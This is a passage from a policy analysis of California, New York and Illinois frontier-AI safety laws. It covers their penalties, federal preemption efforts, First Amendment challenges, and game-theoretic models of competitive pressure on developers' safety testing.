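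Facebook's $5 billion fine was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, or 33 days' worth. Yet its share price rose slightly on the day the news leaked in 2019. Investors already expected a fine of up to $5 billion, so they may just have been relieved to see the matter end. Facebook's revenue grew by more than a quarter in 2019.

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. One dissenter, Rohit Chopra, argued that it left in place the financial incentives that had led to the violations. The majority relied partly on new controls that would last for 20 years, including a privacy committee on the board, regular certifications by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and an independent assessor with access to the company's privacy programme.

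In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order. It cited gaps that the assessor had found, and proposed to stop Meta from profiting from data about users under 18. Meta called this a political stunt and contested it. The accusation doesn't prove that the fine failed, since nobody knows how Facebook would have behaved without it. But the assessor gave the FTC information about the company's internal practices that the $5 billion fine alone would not have provided. The three state AI laws require no similar assessment until the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

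### When a small fine is enough

Of these cases, only the paper mills provide strong evidence that small fines reduced violations. Their regulators usually learned about violations, dealt with the same mills year after year, and could impose much heavier penalties than they normally did. One industry is weak evidence for a general rule, but the other cases help show why each of these conditions matters.

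The day-care centres knew exactly who was late and saw the same parents every day, but they gave no sign of a more serious punishment, and the fine failed. Facebook faced a more serious punishment from 2012, but the FTC didn't use it for seven years, and a company can discount a threat that remote. Cruise's regulators had a sanction that could stop the business and used it within 22 days of the crash, so the company's response didn't depend on the small fines that came later.

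The AI laws meet some of these conditions better than others. Regulators are likely to notice when a required document is missing, but not when a developer shortens an internal test. Repeated dealings are easier to arrange, because the states will receive regular summaries from the same few companies, and New York's new office can gain experience with them. But officials may learn little from years of vague summaries, whereas the mills' regulators received measurements.

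The three laws are weakest on the stronger sanction, suspension. None lets a state suspend a model the way California's DMV suspended Cruise's cars, so California's most credible threat is still a court order under its older Unfair Competition Law.

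## Whether the state laws will stay in force

A developer that skips a test in 2026 might not face a penalty until 2029, so it has to guess whether the law will still be in force by then. L in the first section's expected-cost formula is the chance that it will be. If Congress or a court has a 20% chance of displacing the law each year, the chance that it survives three years is 0.8^3, or about 51%. In the first worked example, lowering L from 80% to 51% cuts the expected cost of a $1 million fine from $80,000 to about $51,000. Even if the law were certain to survive, the expected cost would be only $100,000. Doubt about the law's future therefore lowers the expected cost, but far less than a low chance of discovery does.

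Doubt about whether a law will survive can matter more for spending that a company can postpone. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Suppose a developer can prepare steadily during 2027 for $3 million, or wait and rush the work in the last few months for $4 million (both figures are invented). If it thinks the law has a 60% chance of surviving, waiting costs $2.4 million on average, so it waits. It would start early only if it put the chance above 75%.

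### The executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, about ten weeks after California enacted SB 53. The text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard instead of 50 state ones. Trump gave instructions to several parts of the federal government:

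- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and to make the states on it ineligible for some of their remaining broadband funding.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Its 90 days start when Commerce identifies the onerous laws.
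- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law on deception displaces state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

Commerce's list and the FCC's standard are the most relevant to frontier safety laws. The list must include laws that may violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose or report information, which is the main constitutional objection to laws like SB 53. The order also directs agencies to consider making other grants depend on a state's binding promise not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money, which would leave the law in place but unenforced.

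None of this overrides a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, but an executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials and doesn't bind a state legislature. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, Commerce must still refer a state law to the Task Force, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must block the law. The referral may be optional, because the order lets the Task Force challenge laws that Commerce hasn't listed. To win, the department must show that the state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law, not just that it conflicts with the president's policy.

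Federal agencies can displace state law too, but only with authority from Congress. The FCC regulates communications such as broadcasting and telephone services, which probably don't include AI models. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected the FCC's attempt to stop states from making their own net neutrality rules because the commission lacked the authority.

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on 9 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). Commerce's list was due by 11 March, and the order names only Colorado's law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act by early December. Despite the order, New York finalised its law in March and Illinois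 enacted one in July.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could displace the state laws outright. The table lists the main proposals. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg dates the White House framework to March 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describe the House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) covers a Reuters report on the Senate draft. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the October framework.

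| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | What would replace them | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium on state AI regulation | Ten-year freeze | Nothing comparable | The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Congress would displace conflicting laws | A uniform national policy | A recommendation to Congress |
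| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (House draft) | Three-year bar on making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks, with audits of leading developers twice a year | Not enacted |
| September 2026 | Draft by Senate negotiators | Would override state AI laws | A duty of care, and federal power to block unsafe models | Not enacted |
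| October 2026 | Framework from the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee | Unclear | Measures against catastrophic risk | Not enacted |

The newer drafts would be stricter than the state laws in some ways. The House draft would require more frequent audits than Illinois does, and California requires none. Federal power to block a model would go further than anything in the three state laws. So a developer that expects Congress to replace SB 53 can't assume its duties will get lighter, and money it spends on audits or record-keeping may still be useful under a federal law.

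The penalties in state laws are more vulnerable than the duties. Depending on its final wording, a bar on enforcing state laws could protect a developer that had already broken its framework. If the bar lasted three years, a state's deadline for suing might also pass before the bar ended.

The bar might not cover the Unfair Competition Law, which is the law California has actually used against OpenAI. That law applies to every kind of business, so it doesn't obviously target AI development. OpenAI could still argue that California was using it to target AI development, since the lawsuit challenges how the company tests its models.

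Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the House draft within hours and that unions and consumer advocates objected to it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

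### Compelled speech

A court could strike down a state law without any action by Congress. The most serious objection to the frontier laws is that they force companies to speak, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is making this objection to AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data.

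The outcome depends heavily on which test a court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

| Test | When courts use it | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
| Intermediate scrutiny | For commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
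| *Zauderer* review | For required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

xAI sued in late December 2025, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare AI models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has used only in cases about misleading advertising. He found it too early to decide whether California had required more disclosure than necessary, and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

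xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It asked the court on 18 November to reverse Bernal's decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' concern that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger all three frontier laws. Even so, Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief for the state's side, from a free-speech organisation that wants courts to review factual disclosure laws more leniently.

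On 9 November the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws, and its reasoning may matter more for SB 53 than Bernal's. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, treating those reports as commercial speech and applying intermediate scrutiny. But it found that California probably can't make companies report emissions by suppliers and customers, or publish assessments of how climate change threatens their business. The court rejected the assessments because they required predictions about an uncertain future and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

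The ruling is preliminary. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the judges were divided and that further review is likely. Unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court changes the ruling, the judges in xAI's appeal will normally have to follow it.

### What the rulings mean for frameworks and incident reports

The climate ruling doesn't concern AI, so applying it to the frontier laws is partly guesswork. The incident-reporting requirements look fairly safe because the reports describe past events in the company's own operations, much as emissions reports do. The deception category is a partial exception, because the company has to judge whether the event shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

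It is less clear whether courts would uphold requirements for frontier AI frameworks. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on how they handle topics such as hate speech and misinformation. The court suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. A framework describes procedures the developer has chosen for itself. But the developer also has to discuss catastrophic risk as the state defines it, and could argue that this forces it to take a position on a contested question.

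The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are probably the most vulnerable to legal challenge, because they contain predictions about rare and disputed events. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on risks to children and reduce them, because it required businesses to "opine" on those risks. Those reports were confidential, so confidentiality may not protect the requirement for frontier developers' internal-use summaries either. California could answer that judging whether content harms children means judging other people's speech, while judging whether a model can help make a weapon concerns what the company's own product can do.

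California would also need evidence that the disclosures work. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit credited studies that found that requiring companies to report their own emissions had cut those emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has comparable evidence for safety frameworks. The court also rejected California's claim that it needed the climate laws to prevent misleading speech, because the state hadn't shown that companies routinely misled people. The allegations against OpenAI, if the state proves them, could help show that AI companies do.

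If a court struck down only the duty to publish a framework, regulators would have little left to enforce under the duty to follow one. The whistleblower rules would probably survive, since they mainly govern how companies treat employees. A Ninth Circuit ruling wouldn't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits, although judges there could adopt its reasoning.

### Trade secrets and interstate commerce

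xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". This argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the redaction as far as they can. Transformer likewise reports that a ruling on trade secrets, or on xAI's separate claim that AB 2013 is too vague, would probably threaten other transparency laws less than a broad speech ruling would.

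xAI raised the interstate commerce objection in Colorado. The state's AI Act would have required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in important decisions. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming that the act compelled speech and regulated commerce beyond the state's borders. The Justice Department joined the case later that month and argued that the act itself authorised discrimination. That argument has no obvious application to a law about catastrophic risk.

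The court never decided whether the Colorado AI Act was constitutional. At the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, a magistrate judge paused enforcement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned motion to block the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the order protected companies from penalties and investigation for violations during the pause. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) expected the new law to make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

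A company that had put off complying with the parts of the act that Colorado later repealed would have saved money. But the lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the repeal, because the governor and attorney general had already expressed reservations about it.

The objection that the frontier laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce looks weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state even though it affected farms elsewhere. A developer can meet all three incident deadlines by reporting within the shortest one, which weakens the argument that three reporting systems are too burdensome.

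### Accepting federal rules as a substitute

The states have also prepared for a federal reporting system that doesn't displace their laws. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead. A developer that opts to do so but fails to meet the standard violates SB 53, so California can still seek a penalty. New York and Illinois have similar clauses.

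This could turn voluntary federal guidance into an enforceable rule for any developer that chose to follow it. It would also address the complaint about duplicate reports. But it could weaken enforcement, because the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. If a developer reported only to the federal government, the state might not learn of an incident unless federal officials passed the report on. California's clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer that used it would still have to publish and follow a framework. If Congress prohibited state enforcement, the clause couldn't preserve it.

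### The states copy one another

New York rewrote the RAISE Act using California's text, and Illinois then borrowed from both. Similar laws weaken the argument that companies face an unworkable patchwork. They also make state regulation more durable, because a state court ruling or policy change in one state leaves the other states' laws in place.

Copying can also spread a weak provision. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut its penalties when it adopted California's text. A company that wins a concession in one state can ask the next to match it for consistency. If the shared wording has a constitutional flaw, lawyers can reuse a successful challenge from one state in the others.

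States that copy each other's laws don't necessarily converge on the weakest version. Illinois combined stricter provisions from both of the other laws and added yearly audits, seven months after Trump signed the executive order.

### Whether the threat has changed what developers do

There appears to be no published evidence that the threat of preemption has changed a frontier developer's safety practices or compliance spending. Anthropic published its SB 53 framework in the same month as the executive order, and OpenAI designated its own in May 2026, so neither company treated the order as a reason to ignore the law altogether. OpenAI's later date is not evidence that it was waiting for Congress. xAI has challenged two other state AI laws but does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

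There may be no visible effect partly because SB 53 requires little new spending from the leading developers, some of which had supported the state laws. The Illinois audit requirement should be a better test during 2027, because a developer that expects Congress to override it can save money by waiting to hire an auditor.

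## Whether the laws ease competitive pressure between developers

The developer in the earlier example wants to cut its tests because a rival is about to release a competing model. If each company could rely on the other to finish its tests, neither would lose customers by waiting. A law that gave them this confidence could make both more careful, even if neither ever paid a fine.

### Promises that a rival can believe

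In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why people can gain by limiting their own choices. A rival has little reason to believe a company's promise to be careful if the company would profit from breaking it. The promise becomes a credible commitment if the company first arranges to lose more by breaking it than it would gain, and the rival can then plan accordingly. One of Schelling's examples was the right to be sued. A company needs this right to borrow money, because nobody would lend to a company that no court could force to repay.

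By the same reasoning, developers could benefit from a law that fines them for breaking safety promises. For this to work, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from breaking the promise, and the developer must not be able to cancel the promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Rivals also have to know about the promise, since a secret one can't influence what they do.

Some leaders of AI companies have said they want a commitment of this kind. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, less than a month after SB 53 took effect, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes both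 men.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry can erode caution when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how safe to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

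How much a team minds losing to a successful rival depends on what the model calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own ability or anyone else's, all of them choose the same level of safety:

safety = μ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and μ is the range of possible abilities. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the safety level.

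Suppose μ is 1, so that a team can make up for the largest possible gap in ability by dropping all its precautions. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, both take every precaution. Teams cut precautions because a little less safety gives them a better chance of winning, not because they underestimate the danger.

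Surprisingly, more information can also raise the chance of disaster in the model, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and a μ of 2, so that ability matters more, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's ability, about 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if everyone knows everything.

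This result complicates the case for laws that rely on disclosure, because a transparency report can show rivals what an AI system can do as well as how the company tested it. But the result is about teams knowing each other's abilities, not their precautions, and the teams in the model can't make binding promises, so it doesn't show that publishing safety commitments is harmful. When enmity is low and ability matters little, making every team's ability public can also be safer than each team knowing only its own.

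The model has a single race with a single winner. But developers release AI systems repeatedly, and several can make money at once, so two careful companies may both do well.

### A game between two developers

A simpler game shows what a penalty could change. Two developers each decide whether to be cautious or to rush. Each earns 3 if both are cautious and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the cautious one loses 1. The law imposes an expected penalty, s, on any developer that rushes. The numbers are invented, and the table shows one developer's earnings.

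| | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 3 | −1 |
| Developer rushes | 4 − s | 1 − s |

If the rival is cautious, the developer compares 3 with 4 − s, so caution pays when s is above 1. If the rival rushes, it compares −1 with 1 − s, so caution pays only when s is above 2. This gives three ranges:

| Expected penalty | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
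| Below 1 | Rushes, whatever its rival does | Both rush, although both would earn more if both were cautious |
| Between 1 and 2 | Whatever it expects its rival to do | Both are cautious or both rush, depending on their expectations |
| Above 2 | Takes care, whatever its rival does | Both are cautious |

The lowest range is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading developers.

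In the middle range, the developer's decision depends on how much it trusts its rival. Let q be the chance, in the developer's view, that the rival will be cautious. Caution then earns 3q − (1 − q) on average, or 4q − 1. Rushing earns 4q + (1 − q) − s, or 3q + 1 − s. Caution is better when

q > 2 − s

If the expected penalty s is 1.2, the developer will be cautious only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will be too. Suppose it is only 60% sure. The state could make it cautious by raising the expected penalty above 1.4, or by leaving the penalty alone and requiring disclosures that make the developer more than 80% sure. Disclosure can therefore matter more than a larger fine, but only if the rival really is cautious. If the disclosures show that the rival is rushing, the developer will rush too.

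When s is below 1, disclosure makes no difference, because the developer earns more by rushing even if it is certain that its rival will be cautious. The state AI laws probably put s in this range. One unit in the game is what a developer gains by rushing while its rival is cautious. If that gain is $23 million, as in the earlier example of releasing a model two weeks early, a 25% chance of a single $1 million fine makes s about 0.01. Legal costs, lost staff and damage to the company's reputation would raise s, but they would have to make the expected loss about 90 times larger before disclosure could change the developer's decision.

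A reward for caution has the same effect as a penalty for rushing. If being visibly careful wins a company staff or customers worth 0.5, the penalty needed in each range falls by 0.5. Amodei's argument for a "race to the top" relies on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. His evidence is anecdotal and he has a stake in the conclusion, but published frameworks should make it easier for recruits to compare employers.

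### What rivals can see

Real developers can watch one another and change course. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once that risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. This resembles the middle range of the simple game, except that fear of disaster replaces the fine.

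If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past a certain point. If finding out takes long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops can't count on its rival to notice and follow in time. But faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm unsure of its rival's intentions may wait for the rival to stop first, and quick detection reduces what it loses by waiting.

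Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also consider firms that can slow down and speed up again. They find three ranges like those in the simple game, depending on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

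SB 53 leaves the capabilities of a developer's unreleased models mostly hidden from competitors. A rival can read the developer's framework at any time, but the transparency report comes out only when a new model does, which is too late to respond to a rushed test. The developer's summaries of risk from internal use are confidential, so a rival can't tell how capable the unreleased models are or whether the developer is running the tests it promised.

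Illinois will give rivals a little more information about each other. From 2028, according to Crowell & Moring, a large developer must publish a high-level summary of its yearly audit within 30 days of receiving the report. Rivals have more reason to believe an independent auditor than the company itself. But Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the Illinois Act, told Capitol News Illinois that the audits check whether a developer has complied with its own framework. A company could therefore pass its audit and still release a risky model.

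Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to what their rivals do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a simulated race. In each round, a player could choose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum that varied between groups.

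Raising that maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. The most consistent pattern in the data was that players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to make players less safe, but the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers found these patterns only after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses, and a player in a short game has much less at stake than a company. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea that a developer pays more attention to its rivals than to the size of a penalty.

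### Penalties for broken promises

In the simple game, the penalty s applies to rushing. The three state laws instead penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so s is zero for a company whose framework permits a four-day test.

Suppose the developer has promised three weeks of testing and faces an expected penalty of 1.5 for breaking that promise. Its rival has promised only "appropriate" testing and faces no penalty, so the rival will rush whatever the developer does. The developer loses 1 if it keeps its promise and 0.5 if it breaks the promise and pays the penalty, but it earns 1 if it rewrites its framework before rushing. The penalty therefore encourages the more careful company to lower its standards and does nothing to make its rival raise them.

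A framework is a weak commitment by Schelling's standard because the company can withdraw it. It still has some value because the company must publish any material change, so rivals learn when they can no longer rely on the old promise. But they may learn this up to 30 days late, a long delay compared with the four days a rushed test takes.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers to estimate what a limit on speed could achieve. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its main example assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if all three go at full speed.

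| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| All three spend five times as much of their computing power on safety, but choose their own speed | 54% |
| One developer slows down to the pace that would be best for all three | 57% |
| A common rule holds all three to that pace | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves only about 27% of what the common rule does, because its rivals slow down only partly. Extra safety work helps, but the companies use some of the gain to go faster. The percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check, including the 75%, which comes from another research group's scenario, so the comparison between acting alone and acting together is more useful than any single figure.

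Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The state laws carry penalties, but they don't limit the speed of development either.

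Developers could use the state laws to support an agreement of their own. If they all wrote the same limit on development speed into their frameworks, each could face a penalty for exceeding it. In September, the sponsors of the three laws called for an agreement to slow down, but they didn't propose putting it in the frameworks (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Any company could still withdraw by rewriting its framework, and competitors that agree to limit their development may also break antitrust law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

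### Developers outside the laws

A developer also has to consider rivals that these laws can't penalise. In the simple game, a rival that faces no penalty always rushes. Because the developer knows this, a penalty between 1 and 2 no longer makes it cautious, and only a penalty above 2 would. This matters only if the exempt rival is close enough to take customers or prestige from the others.

The laws leave the clearest gap for developers below the $500 million revenue threshold, who need no framework and face no civil penalty. Because the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, a start-up that earned $300 million in 2026 would be exempt throughout 2027, even if its revenue reached $2 billion that year. Companies that stay below the computing threshold have no duties under the laws. Fewer developers may fall below that threshold as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring cites projections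 that about 30 models will exceed it by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

Foreign developers are harder to classify. The law firm reads the three laws as covering any developer whose models users in those states can access, wherever the company is based. A court might disagree, and a state would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or assets in the United States. If such a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it may not need to do business in any of the three states.

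Work for the federal government is partly exempt. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from the government's lawful activity, and the act doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A developer that adapts a model for military hacking may therefore not have to cover that use in its framework. The law would normally still apply when the company sells the same model to other customers. The exemption could affect competition if developers rush to win a valuable defence contract and the public can't see what precautions they took.

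Supporters of the laws point to their reach within the United States. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the country's AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois. If that is right, major developers are unlikely to leave these states to avoid the laws, because a company with $10 billion in annual American sales spread in the same way would lose about $4 billion a year. Developers also tend to release the same model nationwide, so tests that a company runs because of California's law also protect people in Texas.

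The estimate is weaker evidence about competition. The article doesn't explain how lawmakers calculated it, and "AI market" could refer to sales, investment or jobs. A sales figure would barely include a start-up with no product or a foreign developer with few American customers, but either could be the rival that makes others hurry. The estimate also covers only where the laws apply, so it doesn't measure how strict they are. Even if the three states made up the whole market, a company could still write a framework that lets it rush.

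### Why some developers support the laws

Anthropic supported both SB 53 and the Illinois Act. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged some good points in SB 53 without endorsing it, and it was among the companies that wanted Congress to block state AI laws, according to Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab. In 2026, OpenAI endorsed the stricter Illinois Act and called it one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country.

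A company may support a safety law because it wants to be careful without losing ground to less careful rivals. In the simple game, a penalty of 2.5 on both developers raises each one's earnings from 1 to 3, because both become cautious and neither pays the penalty. Even a company that cares only about profit would welcome that law. A company may also support a law because it costs almost nothing. A penalty of 0.01 leaves both developers rushing and barely reduces their earnings. But both should oppose a penalty of 0.5, which would halve their earnings without changing their behaviour.

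We would therefore expect developers to support the laws if the penalties were either very strong or very weak. The fines are small, and the leading companies already did most of what the laws require, so most of the support is better explained by the laws' light burden. That explanation fits OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois Act less well, because the Act adds yearly audits. TechNet, a trade group, objected to those audits because they require subjective judgments without national standards. Still, OpenAI already had to comply with California's law and would soon have to comply with New York's, so the audits were the main new burden, and they don't begin until 2028.

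OpenAI has described another motive. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from the company's Global Affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee in April that California, New York and Illinois could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Consistent state laws are easier to follow than conflicting ones and could become the model for a federal law. The companies may also want their rivals to have to do some of the same work. Requiring everyone to publish a framework adds little work for a company that already has one, but more for a rival that doesn't.

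A better test is whether a company supports rules that would slow its own releases. Amodei's public position meets this test, since he now calls for federal legislation that would limit how fast Anthropic and its competitors can advance. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors. A limit that applies equally to all developers could help the leader keep its lead, so supporting one doesn't prove that a company is willing to sacrifice anything.

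### Signs that the pressure continues

People inside the companies still described strong competitive pressure after SB 53 took effect. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" that development (full text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

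Amodei made a similar argument in September, warning that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks of AI worse. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, a step it could take alone, but said that limiting the speed of progress would require companies to coordinate. In November he still called the race to the bottom "very real", although he argued that competition over safety was a powerful counterweight.

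Some of these people have reasons to emphasise the pressure. An executive can use it to excuse a rushed release, and a company that wants federal rules has an interest in showing that it can't act alone. The statement from the sponsors of the three state laws is harder to dismiss, because legislators normally want to say that their laws are working. The sponsors described the companies' progress as a "breakneck" race and said that coordinated slowing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

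None of this shows how strong competitive pressure would have been without SB 53, the only one of the three laws in force. The law may have eased the pressure slightly in ways nobody has measured.

A delayed launch would be more direct evidence, but no developer appears to have publicly attributed a delay or a change in a release to one of these laws. OpenAI went ahead with both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra, the main subjects of the Midas Project's accusations. Anthropic initially withheld its Mythos model from the public, but Capitol News Illinois reports that it did so because of the model's power as a cyberweapon. SB 53 could still have changed some releases without any public sign, since a company that finished its three weeks of tests because of the law would have little reason to announce that it had considered stopping after four days.

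## Changes that would raise the cost of a violation

Lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed several ways to make a developer worse off when it breaks a safety promise. Most would raise one term in the expected-cost formula. Fines that grow with revenue raise C, the cost of a violation. Outside audits and rewards for informants raise D, the chance of discovery. Allowing private lawsuits raises S, the chance that somebody sues and wins. Because the formula multiplies its terms, raising one has little effect if another is close to zero.

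### Fines as a share of revenue

The European Union's AI Act ties the maximum fine to the size of the company. *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's rough equivalent of foundation models, that break the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission, the EU's executive, imposes the fine itself and the company can then challenge it in court, whereas California's attorney general has to win in court before a company can be fined.

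In the earlier launch example, a company with $30 billion in revenue gained about $23 million by releasing its model two weeks early and had a 25% chance of a penalty. A maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be $900 million, making the expected cost $225 million, nearly ten times the gain. Under SB 53, the expected cost of one violation would be $250,000.

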